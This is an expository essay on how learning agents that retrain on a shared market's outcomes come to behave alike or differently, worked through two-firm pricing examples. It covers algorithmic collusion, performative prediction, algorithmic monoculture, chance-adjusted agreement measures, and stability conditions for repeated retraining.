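# Convergence among agents trained on a shared market's outcomes

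## How market outcomes become training data

Many businesses let software set prices, make trades or choose recommendations, and the software learns from the results. A pricing program estimates how sales depend on price, chooses a price, and revises the estimate when the next sales figures come in. Trading programs learn from returns in much the same way, and recommendation systems learn from clicks. When several such programs, or agents, work in one market, each agent's actions change the results that the others learn from. Agents that began with different settings or histories may then become more alike, settle into lasting differences, or drift apart.

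Automated pricing is common and not especially new. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study by Chen, Mislove and Wilson, which found that over a third of the vendors of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had already automated their pricing in 2015. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) points out that the software is often much simpler than the deep learning behind modern AI.

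### The loop in four steps

Take two firms, A and B, that sell competing products. Each has its own pricing software, and once a week each program relearns demand from its firm's sales records. The two programs never exchange a message. Both go through the same four steps:

1. Act: each program posts a price for the week.
2. Observe: customers look at both prices and buy, and each firm records what it charged, sold and earned.
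3. Refit: each program adds the new week to its records and estimates afresh how many units it would sell at every possible price.
4. Act again: each program posts the price that would earn the most if the new estimate were right.

Outcome data are records of what happened after agents acted. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn what it observes into an action. Retraining means refitting an agent on newer outcome data, which its own earlier actions helped to produce. Only retraining changes the policy, but an agent can change its price without it. For example, a program with the rule "charge 1 per cent less than the rival" changes its price whenever the rival does, while the rule stays the same.

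Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) analyse sellers of this sort in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*. Each seller's program is myopic, meaning that it picks the price with the highest predicted profit for the coming period, regardless of what that price will add to the records. Baek, Farias and Wu argue that many firms price roughly this way because more elaborate learning methods are complex to build and slow to train.

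Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, has published unusually detailed accounts of a system that works along these lines. *Deep Learning based Forecasting* (Kunz, Birr and colleagues, 2023) describes a demand model that Zalando has used in various versions since 2019. It forecasts weekly sales of each article up to 26 weeks ahead at every discount from 0 to 70 per cent, in steps of 5 percentage points. An optimiser then chooses the discounts. The team tested how much accuracy the model loses without regular retraining, and weekly retraining gave the best results.

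Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026) report in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* that Zalando now prices about 600,000 products at any one time and uses a second, faster model during sales events. The inputs they list for the faster model are Zalando's own recent sales, stock, page views and discounts, along with product and calendar details. They list no rival's prices, although they cite competitive pressure from other retailers as one reason staff have to intervene so often during a sale. Staff also choose among the offers that the optimiser computes, so the agent here is the program together with the people who run it.

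### Two firms in numbers

Suppose that each firm's weekly sales follow the formula

sales = 12 − 2 × own price + 1 × rival's price

and that the product costs nothing to make, so that profit is simply price times sales. When A raises its price by 1, it loses two customers; one goes to B and the other buys nothing. This is the linear demand model of Baek and colleagues with particular numbers put in. The firms do not know the formula. They have only their records.

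Let the loop run for three weeks, with B charging 6 throughout. A tries a price of 4 in the first week and sells 10 units, then tries 5 in the second and sells 8. The straight line through those two points is

sales = 18 − 2 × own price

which is the true formula with B's price of 6 folded into the constant. A's program works out that profit on this line is highest at a price of 4.5, and posts 4.5 in the third week.

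Over the same three weeks, B recorded a constant price of 6 and sales of 4, 5 and 4.5. A's price changes caused all of the variation in B's sales. B's program also cannot estimate how its customers respond to its own price, because it has tried only one, and a demand line of any slope could fit the sales at a single price. To find the slope, B would have to explore, that is, try prices that don't currently look best in order to learn their results.

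Exploration can reduce profit, so designers limit it. In the simplest scheme that Calvano and colleagues describe, the program usually takes the action that looks best but, with a small fixed probability, picks one at random from the whole range. Baek and colleagues confine exploration to an initial phase of random prices, which can also represent the years of manual pricing before a firm bought its software. Working systems explore too. *Promotheus* (Loh, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2022) describes a markdown system for online fashion with long-term randomised hold-outs, which serve partly to check the model's accuracy across the range of possible prices.

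### The benchmark prices

To judge where the loop ends up, we compare its prices with the prices the two firms would set if they knew the demand formula.

Start with A's best reply to a given price r charged by B. A's profit at price p is p × (12 − 2p + r). It peaks where a small change in p makes no difference to profit, which is where 12 − 4p + r = 0. So the best reply is

p = (12 + r) / 4

The competitive price is the price at which each firm is making its best reply to the other. Setting p = r gives 4p = 12 + p, so p = 4. Each firm then sells 8 units and earns 32. Neither firm gains by changing its price alone. If B stays at 4, A earns 30 at a price of either 3 or 5. Economists call this the one-shot Nash price, where "one-shot" means that each firm considers only the current week's profit. The price is well above cost, which is zero here, because the products are not perfect substitutes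 and some customers stay with the more expensive firm.

The monopoly price maximises the firms' joint profit. If both charge p, each sells 12 − p and earns p × (12 − p), which is highest at p = 6. Each then sells 6 units and earns 36. But if B charges 6, A's best reply is (12 + 6) / 4 = 4.5, the price that A's program found above. A then sells 9 units and earns 40.5, while B's profit drops to 27.

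| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| 4.5 | 6 | 40.5 | 27 |

Both firms earn more profit when they both charge 6 than when they both charge 4, but each earns even more by undercutting a rival who stays at 6. If both knew the demand formula and repeatedly chose the most profitable response to the other's last price, starting from 6, they would charge 4.5, then 4.125, then about 4.03, and get steadily closer to 4. Programs that have to estimate demand from their own past data are not guaranteed to do the same.

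Any price above 4 is supra-competitive in this market, whatever caused it. Calvano and colleagues call it collusion only if the firms' strategies reward a rival for keeping prices high and punish it for undercutting. Two firms that both charge 5 earn 35 each, more than at the competitive price, but that profit alone is not enough to tell whether threats hold the price up or both programs have misjudged demand.

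### Learning from data that the learners help to create

Most machine learning theory assumes a fixed source of data. A program that learns to read handwritten digits, for example, does not change how people write them. If two such programs use the same sound method and receive enough examples, both will approach the same answer, and neither can affect what the other learns.

Software that acts on its predictions can change the distribution its data come from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the borrower a high interest rate as a result, and so makes default more likely. In the paper's notation, the ordinary case is a fixed distribution D, and the bank's case is D(θ), the distribution of data that results from using a model with settings θ. Retraining on the new data does not necessarily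 stop the changes, because the retrained model shifts the data again, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains. In the two-firm market, the data depend on the settings of both programs.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes exogenous shifts in data, which would have happened without the model, from endogenous shifts, which result from its use. A heatwave that raises sales of electric fans is exogenous. A price cut by B is harder to classify. B's program made the cut, but it may have been responding to sales it lost because of A's last price, in which case the cut is an indirect effect of A's own pricing. Both the heatwave and the price cut appear in A's records only as changes in sales.

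Adding more weeks of data helps less here than it would in recognizing handwritten digits, because the records cover only the prices that the firms actually charged, and older weeks describe a rival whose policy may since have changed. Calvano and colleagues call the problem non-stationary because the best policy against rivals keeps changing while those rivals are experimenting or learning.

New models are also harder to test. A firm would normally try one out on past weeks, but those weeks show what customers did at the old prices. Kunz and colleagues report this difficulty at Zalando, where price decisions change the environment being forecast.

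### Three ways in which agents share data

B's price of 6 can reach A's program by several routes, and it matters a good deal which one.

The least visible way B's decisions enter A's training data is through A's own results. When A charges 5, it sells 6 units if B charges 4 and 8 units if B charges 6. If A records only its own prices and sales, its data will show two weeks with the same price and different sales, with nothing to explain the difference. Each firm's training data therefore reflect the other's decisions, even though the firms have shared no files.

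Baek and colleagues model this situation, and so does *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022), which gives a practical reason for it. A petrol station that uses PDI Fuel Pricing software records its own prices constantly, but its manager has to check nearby stations' prices by hand from time to time, so its data on rivals may be much coarser.

Agents can also learn from pooled or public records of everyone's actions and results. A table with both firms' prices and sales would in principle let either program recover the numbers 12, 2 and 1 in the demand formula, if the prices had varied enough. Both programs would then be fitting the same data. Public data are usually less complete, because shops display their prices but not their sales.

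Private pools can include more kinds of data. The US Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), filed with a proposed settlement of its case against the rental software company RealPage, describes two products that drew on competing landlords' rental applications, new leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and occupancy figures. It distinguishes between model training, in which the company analyses data to create or adjust a model, and runtime operation, in which the finished model recommends a rent for a particular property. Rivals' data can be used at either stage, so a landlord's program may reflect competitors' results even when it uses none of their current figures.

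Finally, one agent's output can become another agent's training example. If A's developers trained its program to imitate B's prices, B's action would serve as the right answer, and the program would learn to charge 6. It would not learn the outcome, which is that B sold only 4.5 units at that price in the week when A charged 4.5. The same thing happens when developers train language models on text that earlier models wrote. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) treats that practice as another case of the retraining loop.

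### Where the question came from

Economists had this idea first. Hardt traces it to work on economic forecasting by Morgenstern in 1928 and by Grunberg and Modigliani in 1954. Baek and colleagues credit the version with competing sellers to Kirman, in papers from 1975 onwards, and then to Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, who in 2015 studied sellers that estimate demand as if they had no competitors.

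Other researchers separately studied learning programs in simulated markets. In 1991 Arthur introduced economics to reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats actions that have brought good results. In 2008 Waltman and Kaymak had such programs compete by choosing how much to produce. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues had programs set prices instead, and examined both the prices they reached and the strategies they learned. In the same year Perdomo and colleagues named performative prediction and gave it a mathematical framework. Researchers later studied model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on model-generated data. Hardt cites 2024 papers on it by Shumailov and colleagues and by Alemohammad and colleagues.

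These literatures overlap less than one might expect. Hardt reviews earlier work on forecasts, policing, recommendation and generated text but not on pricing algorithms, while Baek and colleagues mostly discuss pricing. Their vocabulary also differs. Baek and colleagues use "estimate-then-optimize" for what control theory calls "certainty equivalence", and the closest method in performative prediction is called "repeated risk minimization".

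## What counts as convergence and when it does harm

Agents converge when they become more alike over time, and a definition of convergence must first specify in what respect. Two pricing programs can converge in their policies, their actions or their errors. Their actions are the easiest to compare, because the prices they set are visible to anyone. Policies are harder to compare because they also cover situations that have not come up yet, and errors are harder because they can be identified only once someone knows the right answer.

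### Policies, actions and errors

The two-firm market is enough to pull these apart. Suppose that B's product now costs 3.75 to make, while A's still costs nothing. A firm with unit cost c makes its best reply to a rival's price r by charging

p = (12 + r + 2c) / 4

If both programs learn this rule, they have the same policy, but their prices settle at 4.5 for A and 6 for B because their costs differ.

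Two agents can also charge the same price while following different policies. Suppose A always charges 4.5 and B copies A's last price. Their prices match from the second week on. The difference would show only if someone changed a price by hand. B would follow a change to A's price, but A would ignore a change to B's.

Equal prices also don't imply equal errors. Suppose both costs are zero again, A's program estimates its sales as 18 − 2.25 × own price, and B's estimates its sales as 14 − 1.75 × own price. Both programs predict the highest profit at a price of 4, so both firms charge 4 and sell 8 units each. A's program had forecast 9 units, one too many, and B's had forecast 7, one too few.

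Agents' errors can also converge while their rules and prices differ. For example, two shops may both forecast far too many sales in the week of a rail strike because neither has a strike in its records.

### Alike at the start and alike in the end

A price gap of 0.5 between two firms counts as convergence if it has shrunk from 2, but not if it was always 0.5. Two firms that install the same software are alike before either has learned anything from the market, so that initial similarity isn't convergence.

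Incentives can also change how similarly agents behave. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a letter or a city. With no reward for matching, two copies of the same model gave the same answer much more often than two people did. When matching was rewarded, copies agreed 72 per cent of the time and people 31 per cent. When differing was rewarded, copies agreed 27 per cent of the time and people 4 per cent. The models responded to the reward without any retraining, so a change in agreement after a change in incentives is not evidence that agents have learned from a market. Testing for such learning requires comparing the same agents under the same incentives before and after retraining.

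Whether an agent's starting point affects where it ends up is also a separate question from whether it becomes like its rivals. If two firms have costs of 0 and 3.75 and keep making best replies, their prices reach 4.5 and 6 whatever prices they start from. If each firm instead charges the average of last week's two prices, their prices become identical within a week but depend on where they started. Both firms move to 5 if they start at 4 and 6, and to 7 if they start at 6 and 8. Both properties are easy to test in a simulation. Comparing one agent across runs with different starting points shows whether the starting point matters, and comparing two agents within a run shows whether they have become alike.

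### Hard cases

Forecasts can converge harmlessly when forecasters learn the truth. Suppose one forecaster starts 10 units too high and another 10 too low, and later they are 1 too high and 1 too low. The gap between their forecasts, and so between their errors, has shrunk from 20 to 2, but the errors still point in opposite directions and the average forecast is still exactly right. Jo, Creel and colleagues (2025) explicitly exclude such cases in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*. They count two algorithms as correlated only if their errors are correlated, because accurate algorithms agree with one another anyway.

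Two shops whose prices match because their costs match are a similar case. If both shops in our market have a unit cost of 1.5, both charge the competitive price of 5, and neither needs to know that the other's cost is the same. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tells businesses that matching prices often result from normal market conditions, and gives wheat as an example. *Illegal Business Practices*, an older FTC page, adds that vigorous competition can drive prices down to a common level. A week in which only one shop's cost changes can show whether costs are the explanation. If A's cost falls to zero and B's stays at 1.5, best replies lead A to charge 4.2 and B to charge 4.8. If their prices stay equal instead, something other than costs is keeping them equal.

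Convergence is harder to judge among the traders, because their actions in calm markets may not show how they would act under stress. Suppose that two programs both hold their shares on every calm day. After a 5 per cent fall, one might sell and the other buy, or both might sell. Their calm-day records would look the same either way. In a simulation in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), several firms train trading agents on heavily overlapping data. The correlation between the agents' positions stayed roughly the same in calm and stressed markets, but the risk of a joint drawdown, in which their portfolios lose value together, rose from 39.2 to 79.3 per cent under stress. The average similarity of the agents' actions would not have revealed this increase. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) makes the same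 point about the average distance between forecasts, and attributes the danger to similar internal representations of the market.

Traders can also sell together without using the same model. In the simulated market of *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), making advisers' automated rules less alike reduced market-wide selling, but having advisers use models from different providers did not. So we would want to know what each of the two traders would do in a crash, which means testing their policies under crash conditions instead of waiting for a crash to happen.

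### Excess agreement

Excess agreement is agreement beyond what accuracy and circumstances alone would produce. To measure it, we need to know how much agreement to expect.

Let two models answer 300 questions with four options each, and let each be right on 80 per cent. If they are independent, the count goes as follows:

- Both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 × 300 = 192 questions.
- Both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 × 300 = 12 questions.
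- If wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the models pick the same wrong one on a third of those 12, which is 4.

They would therefore agree on 196 questions, or 65.3 per cent, even with no connection between them. If they actually agree on 240, the excess is 44.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, turn this into a score called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

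score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here that is 44 / 104, or about 0.42. Zero means as much agreement as independent models of the same accuracy would show, 1 means complete agreement, and a negative score means the models disagree more than independent ones would. An older measure, error consistency, counts any two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ. CAPA counts wrong answers as agreement only when they match, and it can use the probability a model gives each option instead of just its top choice.

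A positive score suggests a shared cause, but that cause may just be that some questions are easier than others. Suppose that 150 of the 300 questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and that each model is right on 60 per cent of the other 150. Each still scores 80 per cent overall. Even if the models are independent on every question, they now agree on 212 of them, and the score is 0.15. The extra agreement comes entirely from the differences in difficulty. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports 38 items in one test on which all 32 models disagreed with the human reference answer, where independence predicts far fewer than one, but notes that differences in difficulty could also produce such clusters.

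In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed two large sets of results, allowing for question difficulty. Much of the excess correlation that earlier methods had found disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. But the correction can go too far. When they compared 40 models of one type (random forests) only with each other, the models seemed uncorrelated, because any question they all got wrong looked hard. The correlation appeared once they added models of other types. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline of expected agreement can explain away any pattern of agreement. They advise choosing baselines on theoretical grounds, trying several, and including varied models.

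*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) presents a more recent measure that addresses a different weakness of CAPA, which assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly even though some wrong options are tempting. Tieman and Markou drop the questions that both models get right, which leaves 108 in our first example, and count how often the two give the same wrong answer. They then use all the other models in their sample of 38 to estimate how often two wrong answers match by chance. If that rate is 60 per cent instead of a third, the expected number of shared wrong answers on the 12 questions that both models got wrong rises from 4 to 7.2. A pair that gave the same wrong answer on all 12 would score (12 − 7.2) / (108 − 7.2), or about 0.05.

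This score still rises when some questions are much harder than others, because the expected number of questions that both models get wrong depends only on each model's overall error rate. If all 38 models give the same wrong answer because they learned from the same text, the baseline will count their agreement as chance.

Outside multiple-choice tests, the baseline for agreement has to be worked out another way. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares models that each pick a fifth of the sentences in a document. Two of them overlapped by 62.3 per cent, but 42.0 points of that came from where the sentences stood in the document, leaving about 20 points of excess. Getting the baseline right took three attempts. In a market, costs, seasons and customers can also make prices similar, and a researcher has to subtract their effect before drawing any conclusion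 from the similarity.

### Do shared errors do harm?

Critics of sameness argue mainly that similar agents make the same mistakes, stop exploring, and compete less. Most of the debate is about monoculture, in which many decision makers rely on the same model or on models that err together. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the usual objections to monoculture either fail or are not decisive.

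If each of five lenders has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting an applicant, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject that person is about 0.03 per cent. If the lenders all use the same model, the chance is 20 per cent. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, show how shared data can lead lenders to wrongly reject the same people even when their models are accurate. If one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group of good borrowers with unusual records, a shared sample of 3,000 past cases has about a 5 per cent chance of containing none of them. Every lender's model may then reject the whole group, with little loss of overall accuracy.

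Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of people excluded depends on the number of places. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will not get one however the firms rank them, and a shared algorithm only changes which ten. Hedden and Raghavan add that separate algorithms can also shut out an entire group, but they concede that a single algorithm is riskier if every available algorithm is extremely biased against one group or another.

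I think the reply works for jobs, the main case Hedden and Raghavan discuss, and probably for lending to the extent that lenders have a fixed sum to lend. It does not apply to decisions without a quota. A shop can offer a discount to any number of customers, so when all shops overlook the same customer, other customers do not necessarily gain. Hedden and Raghavan also set aside common shocks, so their reply does not address the two traders' exposure to them.

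### A better algorithm can make the group worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a more accurate algorithm need not improve decisions on average, even when nothing unexpected happens. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person, using either their own human evaluator or a shared algorithm that ranks candidates more accurately. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

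Suppose three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides the probability of a ranking by 2 for an evaluator and by 2.2 for the algorithm. The algorithm therefore ranks the best candidate first 60 per cent of the time, and an evaluator does so 57 per cent of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival uses its evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
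|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its evaluator | 124.1 | 122.7 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 128.2 | 123.9 |

A firm hires better people with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it and get 123.9 each. They would each have got 124.1 if both had kept their evaluators.

The result has two causes. When both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire gets the runner-up on a list whose errors have already affected the first choice, whereas a fresh ranking would give it an independent assessment. The second firm also does better when the first was less accurate, because better candidates are left. If the algorithm is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it is indifferent between the algorithm and its own evaluator, that firm would lose nothing by going back to its evaluator, and would gain if its rival then did the same. Both firms would therefore be better off with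 evaluators. This remains true if the algorithm is very slightly more accurate, but each firm then strictly prefers to adopt it.

The loss in the table is about 0.2 per cent. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example with a loss of about 4 per cent, but if the algorithm is much better than the evaluators, both firms gain from sharing it. The effect also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. In one standard model, Plackett–Luce, a second opinion is no better than taking the runner-up from the first ranking, so there is no loss. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms that choose their own sources of advice always achieve at least half of the best possible total. This assumes that no candidate has negative value and that rankings are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If rankings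 violate the second condition badly enough, no minimum share of the best possible total is guaranteed.

Hedden and Raghavan's stronger reply is to pool the firms' estimates. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms picked better people when they shared a ranking based on the average of all their estimates than when they ranked candidates separately, and they did worst when they all relied on a single estimate. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that pooling is always practical, since someone has to collect everything the separate firms know. Sellers who averaged their private estimates would also be creating the sort of pooled information that the Justice Department objected to in the RealPage case. The premise still holds, but the known losses are small in normal conditions.

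### Lost exploration

Suppose a price of 5 earns more than a price of 6, but the first few weeks at 5 happen to go badly. A program that always picks the price with the best average so far will switch to 6 and collect no more data on 5. If one program with one set of records sets prices for every shop, they all abandon 5. If the shops keep separate records, one of them may have ordinary weeks at 5 and keep charging it.

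Hedden and Raghavan think this is perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, and they prove a version of it. Their agents choose repeatedly between two options and never explore on purpose. Over a long enough time, agents who share all their results are less likely to identify the better option than agents split into groups with separate results. Success here means that the combined results of all the groups point to the better option, even if a particular group is stuck with the worse one.

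They give reasons why the problem may be smaller in practice. Large platforms experiment deliberately, and customers with varied tastes produce some variety in the data without anyone planning it. In hiring, firms cannot all take the same person, so most have to try someone lower on the list. Even so, in their hiring simulations, keeping information separate led to smaller losses than using an ordinary shared algorithm. A shared algorithm that started with everyone's information led to the smallest losses.

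The point about hiring does not apply to prices. One shop charging 6 does not stop another from charging 6, so neither has to try 5. I would keep this premise for sellers that do not experiment.

### Weaker competition

Hedden and Raghavan's argument does not cover pricing, where sameness can also help firms at their customers' expense. In the model of Jo and colleagues, two firms sell the same product, use algorithms to guess which customers will pay the full price, and offer everyone else a discount. Suppose each algorithm is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, a customer who would pay the full price has a 36 per cent chance (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) of getting a discount from at least one firm. If the algorithms are identical, the chance is 20 per cent. For a customer who will buy only at a discount, it falls from 96 to 80 per cent.

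Both kinds of customer lose. Jo and colleagues prove that if both firms follow their algorithms, consumer welfare falls steadily as the errors become more correlated. The model has no threats or punishments, so this is not collusion in the sense used here. It is also simple, with two fixed prices and firms that know how accurate and how correlated their algorithms are.

Jo and colleagues find that when customers are sensitive enough to price, firms can earn more from correlated errors than from independent ones, because a rival that makes the same mistake will not undercut them. A firm may even reject the most accurate algorithm available for one whose errors are more like its rival's. This weakens Hedden and Raghavan's more general argument that competition should limit monoculture because a firm can profit from information its rivals lack.

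## Retraining when many deployed models shape the data

The comparisons of shared and separate algorithms treated each agent's model as fixed, but the models keep changing when agents retrain. The theory of performative prediction studies when this process stabilizes. Its mathematics also partly addresses the separate question of whether the agents end up alike.

### One model and the data it produces

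Perdomo and colleagues define a distribution map, which links each possible model to the data it would produce. In their basic version of retraining, a firm uses only the data from its latest model, finds the model with the lowest average loss on those data, and deploys that one next. The loss measures how bad the results are. A forecaster might use squared error, and a seller might use negative profit.

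Suppose a shop forecasts whether products will sell out. When it forecasts a 50 per cent chance for a certain kind of product, those products sell out 70 per cent of the time. But the shop gives more shelf space to products with higher forecasts, so every 10 points added to the forecast add 2 points to the true chance. After seeing 70 per cent sell out, the shop forecasts 70. The true chance rises to 74, so the next forecast is 74, then 74.8, and the forecasts approach 75. At 75 the forecast is correct and retraining changes nothing. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces.

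A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss after accounting for its own effect on the data, and here it differs from the stable model. If the shop forecasts 83.3 per cent, only 76.7 per cent of the products sell out, yet the average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183 because the extra shelf space makes the outcome slightly more certain. Retraining would immediately replace this forecast, since 76.7 per cent fits the new data better. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that a firm can check stability using only the data from its current model. To check optimality, it would have to know what data every other model would have produced.

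### When retraining settles

Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities in the analysis of Perdomo and colleagues:

- Sensitivity (ε) is the most that the data distribution can move when the model's settings change by 1. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, which is the amount of probability that has to shift multiplied by how far it shifts.
- Smoothness (β) is a limit on how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the settings or the data change.
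- Curvature (γ) is the least amount by which that slope changes when the settings change by 1. High curvature means that the loss rises steeply on both sides of the best setting.

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Changing the settings by 1 moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most ε × β and moves the best setting by at most ε × β / γ. That last number is below 1 when ε is less than γ/β, so each round of retraining makes a smaller change than the one before. In the shop, smoothness (β) and curvature (γ) are both 2 and sensitivity (ε) is 0.2, so the distance from the stable forecast shrinks to a fifth each round, from 25 points to 5 to 1.

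Perdomo and colleagues also show that none of these conditions can simply be dropped. They construct cases in which retraining never settles when there is too little curvature, no smoothness, or too much sensitivity.

### Several models at once

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner et al., 2022) extends the framework to several learners, each with its own loss and data that depend on everyone's models. Navigation apps all observe the same travel times, which their combined recommendations influence. Ride-hailing platforms each observe their own demand, but passengers compare prices, so one platform's price also affects the others' demand.

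A set of models is performatively stable if each model is optimal for the data that the whole set produces. In a Nash equilibrium, no learner can do better by changing its model, even accounting for how the change would affect its own data. A stable set need not be a Nash equilibrium, because retraining treats the data as fixed.

Both tests give the same answer in the two-firm market. Each firm sells 12 − 2 × own price + rival's price. Suppose both programs are given the fact that raising their own price by 1 loses two customers, and have to relearn only the rest of the formula. If A charges 2 while B charges 6, A sells 14 units. Its program adds back the 4 customers lost to its own price and gets 18, the number A would sell at a price of zero. That number depends on B's price but not on A's, so A's program misses no effect of A's own price, and the stable price is the competitive price of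 4. If a program had the wrong figure for lost customers, its estimate would depend on its own price, and the stable price could be different.

Narang and colleagues calculate sensitivity × smoothness / curvature for each learner. They prove that retraining converges to a unique stable set of models if the square root of the sum of the squares of these values is below 1. The test is simple, but the result tends to rise as more learners join, and it doesn't account for which learners influence which others.

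### The reflexivity matrix

*The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) uses a table called the reflexivity matrix. Each entry is an upper limit on how far one agent's best response can move when another agent changes its model.

The derivation of an entry starts with agent i at its best setting, where the slope (gradient) of its loss is zero. When agent j changes its settings by 1, the data shift, and the slope at i's old setting may move away from zero by up to a, the gradient sensitivity. Changing i's setting by 1 moves the slope by at least μ, the curvature of i's loss. Agent i can therefore return to a slope of zero by moving at most a/μ, which is the entry.

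For firm A, the loss is minus its profit, and its slope at price p is 4p − 12 − r, where r is B's price. Raising r by 1 changes the slope by 1, and raising p by 1 changes it by 4. The entry is therefore 1/4. This agrees with the best reply, which is 3 + r/4. The full matrix is:

| | A's price changes by 1 | B's price changes by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A's best reply changes by | 0 | 0.25 |
| B's best reply changes by | 0.25 | 0 |

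If A's price changes by 1, B's changes by 0.25 a week later, and A's changes by 0.0625 the week after that. For any matrix of such responses, the effects of a starting change eventually grow or shrink by some average factor per round. The spectral radius is the largest factor that any starting change can produce, and here it is 0.25.

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if the matrix's spectral radius is below 1, retraining converges to a unique stable set of models from any starting point. If the market is run twice from different starting prices, the gaps between the two runs after each round are no larger than the matrix applied to the previous gaps. When the spectral radius is below 1, applying the matrix repeatedly shrinks any gap towards zero, so the two runs converge. The same argument applies when the second run is the first run one week later, so week-to-week changes also shrink towards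 zero and prices settle.

The matrix can guarantee convergence in some cases where the earlier test cannot. For example, nine firms might form a ring in which each responds only to the next one, and each response is half the size of the change that caused it. For simple squared losses, the test of Narang and colleagues gives 1.5, which is too high to guarantee convergence, while the matrix's spectral radius is 0.5, below the required limit of 1.

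Settings can swing widely before they converge, even when the radius is low. Suppose B's best reply moves by 2 when A's setting moves by 1, but A's best reply moves by only 0.1 when B's setting moves by 1. The radius is about 0.45, yet a change of 1 in A causes a change of 2 in B before the effects start to fade.

Price competition with linear demand is well inside the safe region if firms know how customers respond to their own prices. Each entry in the matrix is the effect of one rival's price on a firm's sales, divided by twice the effect of the firm's own price. If no firm's sales rise when all firms raise their prices by the same amount, the rivals' effects add up to no more than the firm's own effect. Each row of the matrix then adds up to at most 0.5, so the radius is at most 0.5 for any number of firms.

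### Settling down is not the same as becoming alike

A starts at a price of 2 and B at 6. The left half of the table shows what happens when both firms have the original demand. In the right half, B has more customers, so its constant is 16 instead of 12 and its best reply is 4 + A's price / 4.

| Week | A, equal demand | B, equal demand | A, B's constant is 16 | B, B's constant is 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
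| 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3.875 | 4.125 | 4.125 | 5.125 |
| 4 | 4.03 | 3.97 | 4.28 | 5.03 |
| Limit | 4 | 4 | 4.27 | 5.07 |

With equal demand, both prices converge to 4. With unequal demand, the effect of the starting prices fades just as quickly, because the matrix and its spectral radius are unchanged, but the prices settle 0.8 apart, even though they are equal in week 2. A unique equilibrium therefore removes differences between the firms that come from history, but not those that come from demand, costs or goals.

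Agents can also become alike in a way that still depends on where they started, as with the earlier pair of firms that each charge the average of last week's prices. Every entry in their matrix is 0.5, so its spectral radius is exactly 1.

Firms can become alike even in a market that never settles. Suppose four producers choose how much to make instead of what to charge, production costs nothing, and the market price is 100 minus their total output. Each producer can work out the others' total from the price, and its best reply is half the difference between 100 and that total. In equilibrium each makes 20. A change of 1 by any producer moves each of the others by 0.5, and since each has three rivals, the radius is 1.5. If all four start at 21, they go to 18.5, then 22.25, then 16.6, swinging further from 20 each time until they reach the physical limits of production. If they start with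 different outputs, the differences between them halve every round while these swings grow, so measuring only the producers' similarity would show steady convergence.

### What happens above 1

When the radius is above 1, convergence is no longer guaranteed, but it is still possible. The four producers can reach equilibrium if each moves only halfway to its best reply every week. Starting from 21, they go to 19.75, then 20.06, and soon settle at 20. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest this kind of damping, as well as a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference point. The penalty adds curvature, which lowers the entries in the matrix, but it usually also moves the equilibrium.

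The entries are also upper bounds that ignore direction. If one influence pushes an agent up and another pushes it down, the matrix adds their sizes, even though they may cancel. Mahrous and Di Pietro state that a radius above 1 does not by itself show that a system is unstable.

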